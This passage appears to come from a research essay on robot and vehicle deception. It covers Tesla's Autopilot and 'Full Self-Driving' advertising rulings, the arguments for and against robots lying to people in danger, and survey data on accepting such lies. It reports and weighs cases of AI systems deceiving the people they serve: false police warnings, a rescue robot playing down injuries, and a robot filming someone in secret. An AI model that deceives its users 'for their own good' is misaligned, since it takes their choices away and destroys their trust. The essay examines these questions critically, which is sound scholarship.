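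A late request for the driver to take over is usually due to a limitation of the software, and nobody intends to mislead the driver. Engineers also have an honest reason to wait, since requests made at the first sign of uncertainty would interrupt drivers needlessly, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The maker deceives people if it delays requests to make the system seem to need less help than it does.

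### California's case against Tesla

The most developed official case concerns names and advertising. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023, alleging that the company's website had made driver assistance sound like autonomous driving since May 2021. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) lists the statements at issue as the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and a sentence promising trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when the company made these statements.

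Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) describes the two main arguments Tesla made in June 2024. Tesla said that it had told drivers many times that they must supervise the system, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. The judge, Juliet Cox, declined to dismiss the case before hearing the DMV's evidence.

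After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge concluded that both labels were misleading and broke state law, but for different reasons. The judge said the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". An aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot, so the name has a true reading as well as a false one, and using it is close to paltering. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", which makes it closer to an ordinary falsehood (both rulings quoted in Electrek, 2026, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

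The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

Tesla avoided the suspension. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the company had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Electrek reports that Tesla had also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and begun offering Full Self-Driving only by subscription, at $99 a month.

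In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla also asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether they could leave the car unsupervised, and that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016.

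The argument about disclosures has some support, because nearly all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's experiment understood that they had to pay attention. But disclosures may not be enough, since drivers in the same experiment who understood this still felt freer to eat or use a phone when the material emphasised capabilities. The argument about the future might make sense to someone choosing a car, but it does not help someone who has to decide today whether to watch the road. It also conflicts with how the industry normally uses the term. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus, shared by Tesla itself, that "self-driving" applies only to systems whose users need not pay attention.

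Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the company's own poll found about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. The DMV's long delay is a better argument that Tesla was treated unfairly than that the names were accurate.

### Names outside California

European regulators had more influence over the name because Tesla needed their approval to offer the system. When Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April 2026, they said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports. In October, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading. By then Tesla had offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and it now uses that name on its European websites. It had already made the same change in China, as Electrek reported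 in May 2026. It still sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

Renaming a system does not necessarily change how it is advertised. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that Tesla's German page was largely a translation of the American one. It still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous". Singer and Jenness's results suggest that such emphasis on what the car can do could keep expectations high even under a modest name, although they did not test that combination.

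Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. It also restricts marketing that would probably make drivers think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Most of the Act was not yet in force when Moss and colleagues published their report in March 2026. They recommended considering "Autopilot" and both versions of "Full Self-Driving" for the list of protected terms.

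### Consumer law and vehicle safety rules

Consumer law mainly concerns what a company tells people in order to sell them something, which can make it hard for buyers to sue together. In a separate California case, Tesla customers allege that the company misled them by advertising that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of them sue as a group. The judges held that the customers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the customers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

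Safety regulators look at how the car behaves on the road. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking Full Self-Driving to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The agency is examining whether the system runs red lights and steers into oncoming lanes, which a system with an accurate name could also do.

Injured people and bereaved families can also sue for damages. In August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and a federal judge upheld it in February 2026. Such cases can produce evidence of how a driver's beliefs about the car related to what it did, but only after somebody has been hurt.

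### A false statement during a drive

Neither consumer law nor vehicle safety rules clearly cover a car that gives its driver false information during a drive. If a car sold to the public gave the false police warning, the driver would already have bought the car, and the warning would not describe the product. California's case rested on written marketing, and the appeals court asked what customers saw before they paid. Britain's marketing restrictions would not apply either, because a claim about police does not suggest that the car can drive itself.

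A safety regulator might not notice the problem. The warning makes drivers slow down, which looks like an improvement in crash statistics. If the friend died because of the delay, the death would appear in hospital records, with nothing to connect it to the car.

Other rules might apply in some cases. The European Union's ban on deceptive AI techniques covers those that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so nobody would have to prove that the delay killed the friend. Consumer law could more easily cover a car that lied about itself. Because Tesla sells Full Self-Driving by the month, a car that exaggerated how many crashes it had prevented would help sell the next month's subscription.

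Proof might be easier than in the advertising cases, where Tesla's customers could not show who had read a sentence on a website. A car could record every warning it gave, who was driving, and what its sensors detected at the time. Investigators would need access to that record, and a maker with something to hide would have good reason not to keep one.

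## Whether a robot may lie to someone in danger

Most people think it is sometimes right to lie to prevent something much worse. Danaher gives the example of someone who lies to the Nazi authorities about Jews hiding in the basement. If a person may lie to save a life, it is not obvious that a robot should have to tell the truth and let someone die. But the person in Danaher's example deceives the people causing the danger, whereas a driving assistant that falsely warns of police, or a rescue robot that plays down a victim's injuries, deceives the person it is supposed to protect.

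### The argument for permission

Isaac and Bridewell, who defend deception by robots, argue that truthfulness and morality do not always go together. An article in Gizmodo Australia illustrates this with two film robots. The android in *Alien* endangers the crew on secret orders and then tells them truthfully how poor their chances are, while R2-D2 in *Star Wars* lies to get the plans for a terrible weapon to the rebels. According to Danaher's summary, Isaac and Bridewell hold that a robot may deceive someone if doing so serves a greater good.

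Shim and Arkin "strongly believe" that robots should be able to deceive people for those people's benefit, and their rescue robot would do so to calm frightened victims. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers and colleagues report a more general argument that a machine may harm others if it always reveals the truth. They also note that some researchers want machines to be completely truthful, because people could use deceptive machines maliciously.

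A full argument for lying to someone in an emergency needs four premises:

1. The lie will probably prevent serious harm.
2. The truth would not prevent it.
3. There is no time to persuade the person.
4. The person would later approve of the lie.

### Whether the lie prevents harm

On the hospital drive, slowing down makes a crash less likely but delays the friend's treatment. In the earlier example, the friend had between 7 and 17 minutes left, and keeping to the limit saved them with a probability of 0.7. There are no police, so a driver who speeds and doesn't crash arrives in 7 minutes, which is always soon enough. If there is no crash, the lie therefore lowers the friend's chance of survival by 30 percentage points. If a crash would kill both people, the lie would save lives on average only if speeding carried more than a 15% risk of a crash (2 × 0.15 = 0.3).

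A lie that slows the car for a single dangerous bend is easier to defend. If it adds 10 seconds to the drive, the friend's chance falls by about 1.7 percentage points, and a crash risk of just over 0.8% would justify the lie. However, a driver who expects police is unlikely to speed up again after 10 seconds.

Suppose rubble has crushed a victim's leg and the rescue robot says the leg is only bruised. The victim may become calmer and keep still. But a victim who believes the robot may also try to pull the leg free, or not bother to mention that the foot has gone numb. Shim and Arkin account for the possibility that a lie will not help by having the robot act truthfully if none of its stored cases shows a benefit from deception.

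### Whether the truth would work

The assistant could tell the driver the truth about the bend, or point out that a crash would kill the friend. In the driving experiment, no group heard an honest safety warning, so nobody knows whether one would have slowed as many drivers as the lie did. A rescue robot has even more true things to say. For example, it could say that it has told the rescue team where the victim is, and that keeping still will help. It could also not mention how bad the injury is unless the victim asks.

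The truth may fail to change what someone does because they are too frightened to take it in, or because they understand it and accept the risk. For example, an evacuee might turn back into a burning building for a dog. A robot could probably stop them by saying falsely that a neighbour has already carried the dog out. The truth, that smoke will fill the corridor within a minute, might not stop someone who is willing to risk their life for the dog. The second premise then holds, but the fourth is less likely to, because a person who knowingly accepted the risk may never forgive the robot.

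### Whether there is time to persuade

A driver approaching a bend too fast has no time for a discussion. In the simulated drive, however, the assistant gave its false warning as the car set off, so it had several minutes to explain the danger of speeding. A trapped victim is in severe danger but may wait hours for rescuers to clear the rubble, which gives a robot time to answer questions or put a human rescuer on the radio.

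Lack of time justifies a temporary lie at most. Once the car is past the bend, the assistant can admit that it saw no police and explain why it said otherwise. If it keeps up the lie, it needs another justification.

### Whether the person would approve

Whether people approve of the lie afterwards depends partly on luck. A driver may forgive the assistant if their friend survives, but probably won't if the friend dies on the way, even though the assistant made the same decision on the same evidence. Asking people afterwards also leaves out anyone who died because of the lie.

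Doctors once made a similar assumption about their patients. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), quote a Hippocratic text that advises physicians to conceal most things from patients, because many have got worse after learning about their condition. They note that support for withholding bad news has since fallen significantly among doctors and patients.

A fairer test is whether the person would have agreed beforehand, without knowing how things would turn out. A car could ask its owner during setup whether it may give false warnings in an emergency. But *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a robot lost people's trust merely by suggesting that it could lie. An owner who had agreed to the setting might doubt true warnings too. The friend on the back seat, who suffers most from the delay, would not have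 agreed to the setting at all.

### A robot that misjudges the situation

Even if the premises are sometimes true, a robot has to recognise when they are. Suppose a lie is necessary on one urgent drive in 100, and the assistant recognises 90% of those drives but also wrongly picks out 5% of the others. Over 10,000 urgent drives, it would lie 585 times, and only 90 of those lies (about 15%) would be necessary. Chakraborti and Kambhampati consider doubt about a lie's consequences the main objection to deceiving people for the greater good.

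Sharkey and Sharkey explain why such mistakes are hard to avoid. A robot looking after children might have to distinguish a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster, and programmers cannot anticipate every such situation. An emergency is likely to produce situations that nobody planned for.

One reply is that people also misjudge emergencies, and a robot that always tells the truth can make fatal mistakes too. A car may even be better than its driver at judging how fast it can take a bend. This is a good reason to let the car give advice, but a weaker one to let it lie. If the car says the bend is too tight, a driver who takes it every day can recognise the mistake. If it falsely says there are police ahead, the driver never hears the real reason for slowing down and cannot correct it.

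### A choice that belonged to the person

The driver may know that speeding is dangerous and still think the risk is worth taking for the friend. A false warning takes that decision away without the driver noticing. Medical law protects such choices even when the risk is small. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the British case Chester v Afshar (2004), in which the court ruled against a surgeon who had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis.

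A defender of the lie can answer that the choice was never the driver's alone, because speeding also endangers pedestrians and other drivers. This is true, but the lie is then justified by protecting other people, so the driver's later approval no longer matters much. The car could also protect them honestly, by limiting its own speed and telling the driver that it is doing so. That restricts the driver more than a warning they can ignore, but at least the driver knows what has happened and can object.

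For the rescue victim, the better reply is that someone in shock may be unable to make a considered choice, and may have nothing to decide for the next few minutes anyway. That reply no longer works once the victim has a decision to make, such as whether to agree to an amputation or phone their family. A victim who believes the injury is slight might put off that call until it is too late.

### Later warnings

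If the driver finds out about the lie, they may trust the assistant less, as people did in most of the studies that Melo Cruz and colleagues cite, and may then ignore it when it tells the truth.

Suppose a lie has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a death, and the driver has a 50% chance of discovering it. Each later warning is true and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a death. If a driver who discovers the lie ignores every later warning, the lie leads to more deaths than it prevents, on average, after more than 20 warnings (0.5 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.01), or about five months at one warning a week.

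These numbers are invented, and discovering the deception may do less damage than they imply. Even a driver who distrusts the assistant may slow down to avoid being stopped by the police. The objection is also weaker for a rescue robot, because most victims will meet it only once, though other people may hear what it did. Arkin, whose laboratory has built robots that deceive, warns in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* that people may eventually be unable to believe their own intelligent devices.

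The driving experiment makes this drawback look worse. The false warning slowed only about 20% of drivers. The rest gained nothing from the lie but could still discover it.

### Harm to other people

The Sharkeys judge a robot's deception by its harm to society as well as to the person deceived. They accept that some deception by robots is harmless fun, and that the robot seal Paro can improve people's health and well-being. Melo Cruz and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they describe the Sharkeys as rejecting all deception by robots.

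Their concern about wider harm applies to the rescue robot. Suppose the victim tells a paramedic that the robot found only a bruise. If the paramedic believes this and treats someone else first, the lie has misled the paramedic, whom nobody meant to deceive. The Sharkeys also worry that robots that seem to understand more than they do will be put in charge of decisions they are not fit to make, and a rescue robot known for calm, confident assessments could be one of them.

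Someone who judges lies by their consequences can count these harms too, but the robot would have to predict them within seconds. The Sharkeys would therefore put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as drug regulators do. They would prohibit robots for sensitive uses, such as caring for young children or vulnerable older people, unless the maker had convincing evidence of a benefit. Applying this rule to lies in emergencies would effectively ban them unless regulators accepted evidence from simulations, because no trial can put people in real danger.

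### Loyalty and betrayal

Danaher argues that a lie about the outside world is no worse when a robot tells it than when a person does. By this reasoning, if a passenger may falsely claim that police are nearby to stop a driver from crashing, the car may tell the same lie. Danaher is more worried about robots that conceal their abilities or purposes, which can amount to betrayal.

This argument relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thick and thin relations. Friends and family have thick relations, held together by a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they owe one another loyalty. A buyer and a seller have a thin relation and owe each other little beyond their contract and basic moral rules. Danaher thinks that a companion robot can enter a thick relation with its user, and that it betrays them if it secretly works against their interests. A self-driving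 car may remain in a thin relation with its passengers.

A victim who has just met a rescue robot has no shared history with it. But Danaher points out that some professional roles, such as lawyer or trustee, carry duties of loyalty without friendship, and a rescuer's role could reasonably carry them too.

A lie that protects the user's interests is not disloyal in Danaher's sense, so the objection is strongest when the robot has a hidden purpose. If the assistant slows the driver down mainly to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, it has concealed whose interests it serves, even if the driver also becomes safer.

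These objections allow a brief lie that prevents an immediate death, provided that no true statement would work and the person has no important decision to make before the robot can correct it. The false police warning in the driving experiment doesn't meet these conditions, because the assistant had time to explain, the delay endangered the friend, and the driver had an important decision to make.

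### What people accept

Researchers have asked people to judge robot lies in homes, shops, games and a search team. None of these surveys put respondents under time pressure or asked about a lie told to avert immediate danger. A survey also could not settle what is right. Danaher cites experiments in which people expected robots, more than humans, to judge actions by their consequences, but points out that such findings describe people's attitudes without showing which attitudes they ought to have.

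Rosero and colleagues, in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), had 498 people each read one of three scenes:

- A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon (external-state deception).
- A robot in a shop falsely complains of pain while moving furniture (superficial-state deception).
- A robot housekeeper secretly films a visitor (hidden-state deception).

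| Scene | Approval, −100 to 100 | Deceptiveness, 0 to 100 | Thought someone else was also deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 21% |
| False pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 25% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 80% |

People thought the lie about the husband was about as deceptive as the false pain, but approved of it much more. Asked to justify it, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing the woman's feelings. Only 10 said nothing could justify it, compared with 58 for the secret filming. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, a news article about the study, says most participants thought the filming was unjustifiable, but the 58 were only about 36% of those who read that scene.

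This gives some support to lies that protect people, but it is not strong evidence about a false police warning. The scenes differ in much more than the type of deception. The woman with Alzheimer's is distressed and the robot is being kind to her, while the filming does not benefit the visitor. Opinions on the lie about the husband also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Rosero and colleagues also made people wait about 30 to 45 seconds with the text on screen before they could move on to the questions, so people were slowed down rather than put under time pressure.

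### Pills, swimming and board games

Melo Cruz and colleagues ran three online surveys of American adults in early 2023. The first, with 86 respondents, described a human deceiver. The second, with 82, described a robot in the same situations, and the third, with 78, added videos of the robot. In one scenario, an instructor falsely encourages a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, a swimming teacher makes an insincere promise to catch a child who jumps into the deep end. In the third scenario, the deceiver deliberately plays badly at the board game Connect 4 or lets the other player cheat.

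Respondents answered several yes-or-no questions about each scenario, so the table gives percentages of answers, not of people.

| Answers that accepted deception | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

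Most answers rejected deception in pill sorting and swimming, whether the deceiver was a human or a robot. These majorities are large enough to be convincing even though one person's answers are not independent of each other. The evidence that people are stricter with robots is much weaker. The gap between a human and a robot in pill sorting was 10 points, which is smaller than the 15-point difference between the two robot surveys on swimming, where acceptance rose from 18% to 33%. Both surveys described the swimming scenario in text, because the researchers did not want to put a child in danger to film it. Either the two groups of respondents differed, or the videos of the other scenarios affected their answers.

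Melo Cruz and colleagues warn against comparing the scenarios directly, because they differ in more than their stakes. The responses therefore may not show that people accept deception when little is at stake and reject it when the stakes are high. Even the word "game" might have made people more tolerant. The deceptions also work differently, since false praise for pill sorting can continue unnoticed, while the child discovers the truth on hitting the water.

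Among people who thought a robot should never deceive someone sorting pills, 61% in the text survey and 65% in the video survey said that the deception could have fatal consequences. They worried that a learner who hears false praise may go on to take the wrong pills. In the text survey, 19 of 81 people would let the robot deceive a frustrated older adult who was sorting well, but only 10 of 82 would if the person was sorting badly, which is consistent with this worry. People who oppose deception in pill sorting might still accept a false police warning, because that lie would prevent danger rather than cause it.

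The explanations also seldom mentioned the learner's emotions, whereas victims' emotions are central to Shim and Arkin's case for deceiving them. But a learner's frustration with a pillbox is much milder than the panic of someone trapped under rubble.

### Language models in 2023

In October 2023, Rogers and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, the same scenarios and compared their answers with those of 82 people. The models that gave answers almost always agreed with the human majority that a robot should not lie about pills or swimming. Most were stricter than people about games and opposed letting an older adult win. Cohere's model, Coral, refused to answer anything. The researchers asked each model about each scenario only once, and newer models have since replaced all six, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

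### Lies within a rescue team

Chakraborti and Kambhampati came closest to studying an emergency. They asked 147 people to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. One group judged their own deception of a human teammate, another judged a robot's deception of a human, and a third judged their own deception of a robot. In one case, the deceiver falsely reported that an area was clear so that the teammate would search elsewhere. In another, the deceiver falsely blamed a detour on a blocked door because the real reason took longer to explain. In a third, the deceiver blocked the teammate's path to make them open a locked door.

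Opinions were sharply divided. People judged a robot that deceived a human much as they judged a human who did so, and were more willing to deceive a robot. The people deceived were fellow rescuers, not victims, and the deception saved effort and communication rather than protecting the teammate from immediate danger.

The researchers also asked whether the deception would still be acceptable if the teammate was likely to find out from a replay. The likelihood of discovery made little difference to opinions about the false report of a clear area, but support fell for the false explanation and the blocked path, especially when the teammate was human. People who accept a deception only if it stays secret probably do not expect the deceived person to approve of it later.

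## How little research there is, and why

Researchers have seldom surveyed people about robots lying to someone in immediate danger, or tested such lies in experiments. The best starting point for counting these studies is the 2025 systematic review of robot deception by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi. It lists its search terms and selection rules, so other researchers can repeat the search and check for studies it missed.

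### Sixteen experiments

In January and March 2024, Esposito and colleagues searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language publications containing "deception" together with "robot" or "robotic". They found 439 records, including one from another paper's references. They removed 148 duplicates, screened the remaining 291, assessed 70 reports in detail and kept 16 studies of how people respond to a robot's deception.

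The 16 studies appeared between 2010 and 2023, which is little more than one a year. That rate is a better sign of neglect than the drop from 439 records to 16, because many of the 439 were about something else, such as robots that deceive other robots or detect human liars.

The review gives a total of 2,663 participants, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 2,834. The difference, 171, equals the combined size of two of the three groups in Dragan and colleagues' work on deceptive motion (120 and 51 people), so the total probably leaves them out. With either total, more than half the participants come from one study, in which 1,565 people judged written scenes. The other 15 studies average about 85 people each.

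The table sorts the 16 studies in the larger total by setting. The games category includes two studies in which people guessed which object a robot was heading for.

| Setting | Studies | Participants | Danger | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and guessing tasks | 8 | 489 | No | In some |
| Robots displaying emotions | 4 | 172 | No | No |
| Exercise and pill sorting | 2 | 247 | No | No |
| Written scenes | 1 | 1,565 | On paper at most | No |
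| Driving | 1 | 361 | Pretend | Yes |

Some of the games were fast. In the one by Vázquez and colleagues, the robot adjusted the results among players who reacted within half a second or a second, but players risked only losing a round. The pill-sorting study was neither dangerous nor urgent, because Shim and Arkin's robot gave false feedback about memory questions, not about the pills.

Only the driving experiment combined danger with urgency, and its danger was pretend.

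The review's categories make this easy to overlook. Esposito and colleagues sort deception by what it is about, how the robot carries it out and whom it benefits, but not by how much is at stake or how long the person has to decide. They class the false police warning as neutral, neither helping nor harming the driver or the robot. This seems inconsistent with the assistant's explanation to some drivers that it had lied to prevent reckless driving.

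They also suggest that robots in safety-critical situations could use deception to influence people for the better. The driving experiment is the only one of the 16 set in such a situation, and it measured speed and trust, not whether anyone ended up safer. The gaps they list for future research include other cultures, comparisons between age groups, deception by omission, long-term effects and direct comparisons between robots and people, but not danger or time pressure.

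### What the search left out

A search for "deception" can miss experiments that use words such as "cheating", "lying" or "trust violation" instead. Esposito and colleagues accepted only studies that explicitly described the robot's behaviour as deceptive, which they say kept their review precise. The 16 studies they reviewed don't include the spaceship game in which Sebo and colleagues' robot broke a promise, or the rock-paper-scissors games in which Yasuda and colleagues' robot changed its gesture to win.

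Besides unplanned deception, the researchers left out studies in which people judged an imaginary robot deceiving someone else, which rules out Chakraborti and Kambhampati's survey about an earthquake search. Including the study with 1,565 participants seems inconsistent with this rule, since it also used written scenes. Shim and Arkin's work on a method for choosing when to deceive disaster victims had no human participants, so it didn't qualify either. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed unpublished work and studies in other languages.

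Including the missing games would raise the total, but none of them involves a dangerous situation. A stronger candidate for inclusion is a virtual evacuation study by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in which a robot gave people a misleading reason to follow it. The researchers were studying explanations, so a search for "deception" could easily miss their paper.

Counting that simulation would raise the number of experiments with both danger and urgency from one to two. There may be others like it, in which a false statement was part of the design but not the subject of the study. The driving experiment is the only one that meets the review's rules, but other relevant experiments probably exist.

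### Research since early 2024

Newer work has added participants but mostly kept the same settings. In September 2024, Rosero and colleagues described *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* as some of the first evidence on how people judge robot deception. Its scenes involved care, retail and housekeeping. Also in 2024, Salem and Sumi tested false lessons on 22 school pupils.

Two experiments from 2025 tested adults with physical robots. In one, *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, researchers recruited 91 people and analysed the results of 90. They told participants that a robot would hand them something, but not that it would tease them first. They chose the ice-cream seller's routine because it keeps deception safe and always ends with the customer getting the cone. They note that earlier research on the possible benefits of robot deception was mostly limited to games.

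In the other experiment, reported in *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people bet chocolate coins on the position of a card, in a game with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One robot acted as the dealer and the other gave advice. For half the participants, the adviser was right nine times and then wrong in a final double-or-nothing round, so anyone who followed it lost everything they had won. The loss was real but small, and everyone received ten coins at the end regardless. The researchers ask for future studies with more meaningful consequences.

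None of these studies put people in an urgent situation, real or simulated, where a mistake could injure someone. The study most likely to be added to the count is *Lie, Repent, Repeat* (2024), in which Rogers and colleagues continued their work on apologies after deception. Kox and colleagues (2025) simulated a dangerous military mission, but the partner that led people into a hazard had failed to warn them rather than lied to them.

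Theoretical work mentions emergencies more often. Babel and colleagues describe four levels of humanlike deception. At the strongest level, a machine presents itself as having a self and emotions, which they reserve for rare life-or-death cases. One of their examples is a robot that tells a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die." They propose that a robot might do this only with prior consent or while human help is on the way. They don't test the idea, and they apply their framework to three earlier studies about guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, asking someone to make way for a cleaning robot, and a robot running an experiment. It would also be hard to hold the detailed consent dialogue they require with a stranger who is about to jump.

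Workshops show where researchers are turning their attention. A half-day workshop in August 2025 covered deceptive robot "personas", the humanlike characters that designers give to social robots (RPTU, 2025). Another, on ethical deception, was scheduled for 24 August 2026 in Kitakyushu, Japan (IEEE RO-MAN, *ROMAN 2026 Technical Program*, 2026). Its announcement lists healthcare, education, caregiving and the home as the settings of interest (ISPR, *Call*, 2026).

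The workshop's organisers included Rogers, who led the driving experiment, and Wagner, who worked on the mock fire, so they can hardly have overlooked emergencies. Its listed topics could also have covered emergencies, since they included risks to vulnerable people and who decides when a robot may deceive. But the workshop's page, IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), emphasises reducing distress and improving therapy and learning, and names older people, patients and children as groups to protect. Sumi's invited talk, *Designing Ethical Deception in Human–Robot Interaction*, presented deception as a fundamental part of design and not merely a defect. Of the 19 entries on the workshop's reading list, *Related Work*, only the driving experiment has "high-stakes" in its title, and the only entry on search and rescue is Shim and Arkin's computational method.

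Emergencies appear in this literature as a reason for doing the research. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues say that playing down injuries can be crucial when rescuing frightened victims, but they propose to test false praise in a code-breaking game. Shim and Arkin asked the older adults in their pill-sorting study whether they could accept deception that strictly benefited people in settings such as search and rescue. Acceptance was slightly higher than for general statements about deception, but the study did not involve a rescue.

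### The same problem under other names

Some readers may object that researchers already study this problem under another name. Overtrust is the best example. The mock fire, the later unannounced alarm and Holbrook and colleagues' two drone experiments together had 712 participants, about twice as many as the driving experiment. Researchers who write about deception know this work. Babel and colleagues cite the drone experiments, and *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots and informed consent, cites both the mock fire and Shim and Arkin's classification of robot deception.

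Overtrust experiments are good evidence about whether people would obey a lying robot, but much weaker evidence about how they would react once they learned it had lied. Volunteers in the mock fire didn't learn that the robot had chosen to mislead them, so the experiment can't show whether, after learning this, they would follow it again, warn other people or blame its maker.

| Field | Covers | Leaves out |
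|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Obeying a robot that is wrong | Finding out that it lied |
| Automation failure | Missed hazards, silent faults and late requests to take over | Errors that serve a purpose |
| Cybersecurity | Outsiders who make a machine send false information | Lies that the maker wrote or the system learned |
| Consumer protection | What companies tell buyers | False warnings during use |

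The last three fields each deal with part of the problem. Cybersecurity, which Esposito and colleagues excluded from their review, is relevant because a hijacked evacuation robot could send people to a blocked exit just as effectively as one built to lie. But keeping intruders out would not stop a false warning that the manufacturer had programmed. Researchers who study automation failure can measure how quickly a driver reacts when a system misses an obstacle, but random misses are not timed for the moment when the driver is least able to check, as a deliberate deception could be.

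The objection therefore holds for obedience, where the evidence is better than a search for "deception" suggests. It is much weaker for motives, discovery and later trust, which few studies besides the driving experiment have examined.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Researchers have documented some of the facts behind each common explanation for the lack of research. They usually have to infer that those facts led to fewer studies, because people seldom publish their reasons for not doing a study.

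| Explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics boards bar real danger | Researchers expect boards to refuse | That this also holds back simulations |
| Simulations lack real stakes | Researchers acknowledge the limitation | That it discourages them |
| Social robotics favours care and play | Studies, workshops and stated choices of setting | Why the preference persists |
| People take lies for errors | Some experiments, with a strong exception | That lies go unstudied as a result |
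| Many doubt that robots can deceive | Researchers and participants say so | That the doubt reduces research |
| Safety engineering assumes honest machines | Definitions of overtrust that omit honesty | That engineers in general assume it |
| Few robots advise people in emergencies | Some researchers choose settings where robots already work | How few there are, and the effect on research |
| Language models attract the attention | Recent workshops and projects | That emergencies would otherwise have received it |

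### Ethics boards and pretend danger

The best-documented explanation, from Melo Cruz and colleagues, is that staging scenarios with ethical dilemmas may expose people to physical or emotional harm, so it may be wrong and review boards are unlikely to approve it. Researchers therefore often use vignettes instead. Melo Cruz and colleagues write that they know of no method that is both more realistic than vignettes and safe for participants.

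This would be too strong as a statement about emergencies in general. Wagner and Rogers, two of the co-authors, had already worked on the mock fire and the driving simulation, both of which made people act without endangering them. But Melo Cruz and colleagues were studying whether people think it right to deceive a learner who could come to harm. That situation is harder to stage safely because someone would have to be the learner at risk.

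The ethical limit explains why nobody has studied robot lies under real danger, but not why so few researchers have studied them under pretend danger. Researchers have already filled a corridor with smoke and set off an alarm without warning. An ethics board would have more to consider if the robot also lied, because participants would be misled about both the emergency and the robot. But a study doesn't have to stage a frightening emergency, since the driving experiment used nothing more alarming than a message on a screen.

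Researchers also limit themselves, and may drop the most dangerous version of a study before applying to an ethics board. Salem and Sumi call experiments on emotional deception very risky, especially with children, and say they chose a safer approach. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues chose an educational game because deception would do less harm there than in healthcare or security, and because they could stop if a student became distressed. Melo Cruz and colleagues wanted to explore situations less extreme than the trolley problem, a puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should kill.

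The lack of real danger in simulations is a weaker explanation for the shortage of research. It limits what the results can prove, but researchers have still run virtual evacuations with faulty robots. Rosero, quoted in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, considers simulated interactions an improvement on written scenes, which provide a baseline for later experiments.

Cost may matter more. Rosero says that written scenes let researchers collect many people's opinions at a controlled cost. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants took just under five minutes and earned about $13 an hour, so paying all 507 recruits would have cost roughly $550. Heimann Saadon and colleagues gave each of their 48 participants a $15 gift card or course credit, which would have cost up to $720 for about a tenth as many people. They also needed two robots, a researcher to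 operate them and several people to analyse the interviews. A mock emergency would also require a building, safety staff and time to look after anyone who was frightened.

### Lies that look like faults

If people mistake a robot's lie for a fault, they will report a fault, and researchers who follow it up will study reliability rather than deception. Several experiments suggest that people do make this mistake. Some people who played rock-paper-scissors with the robot Nico attributed its false announcements to a mistake or poor programming. Esposito and colleagues report that in Vázquez and colleagues' game, people who were more suspicious of the robot also agreed more strongly that it was malfunctioning.

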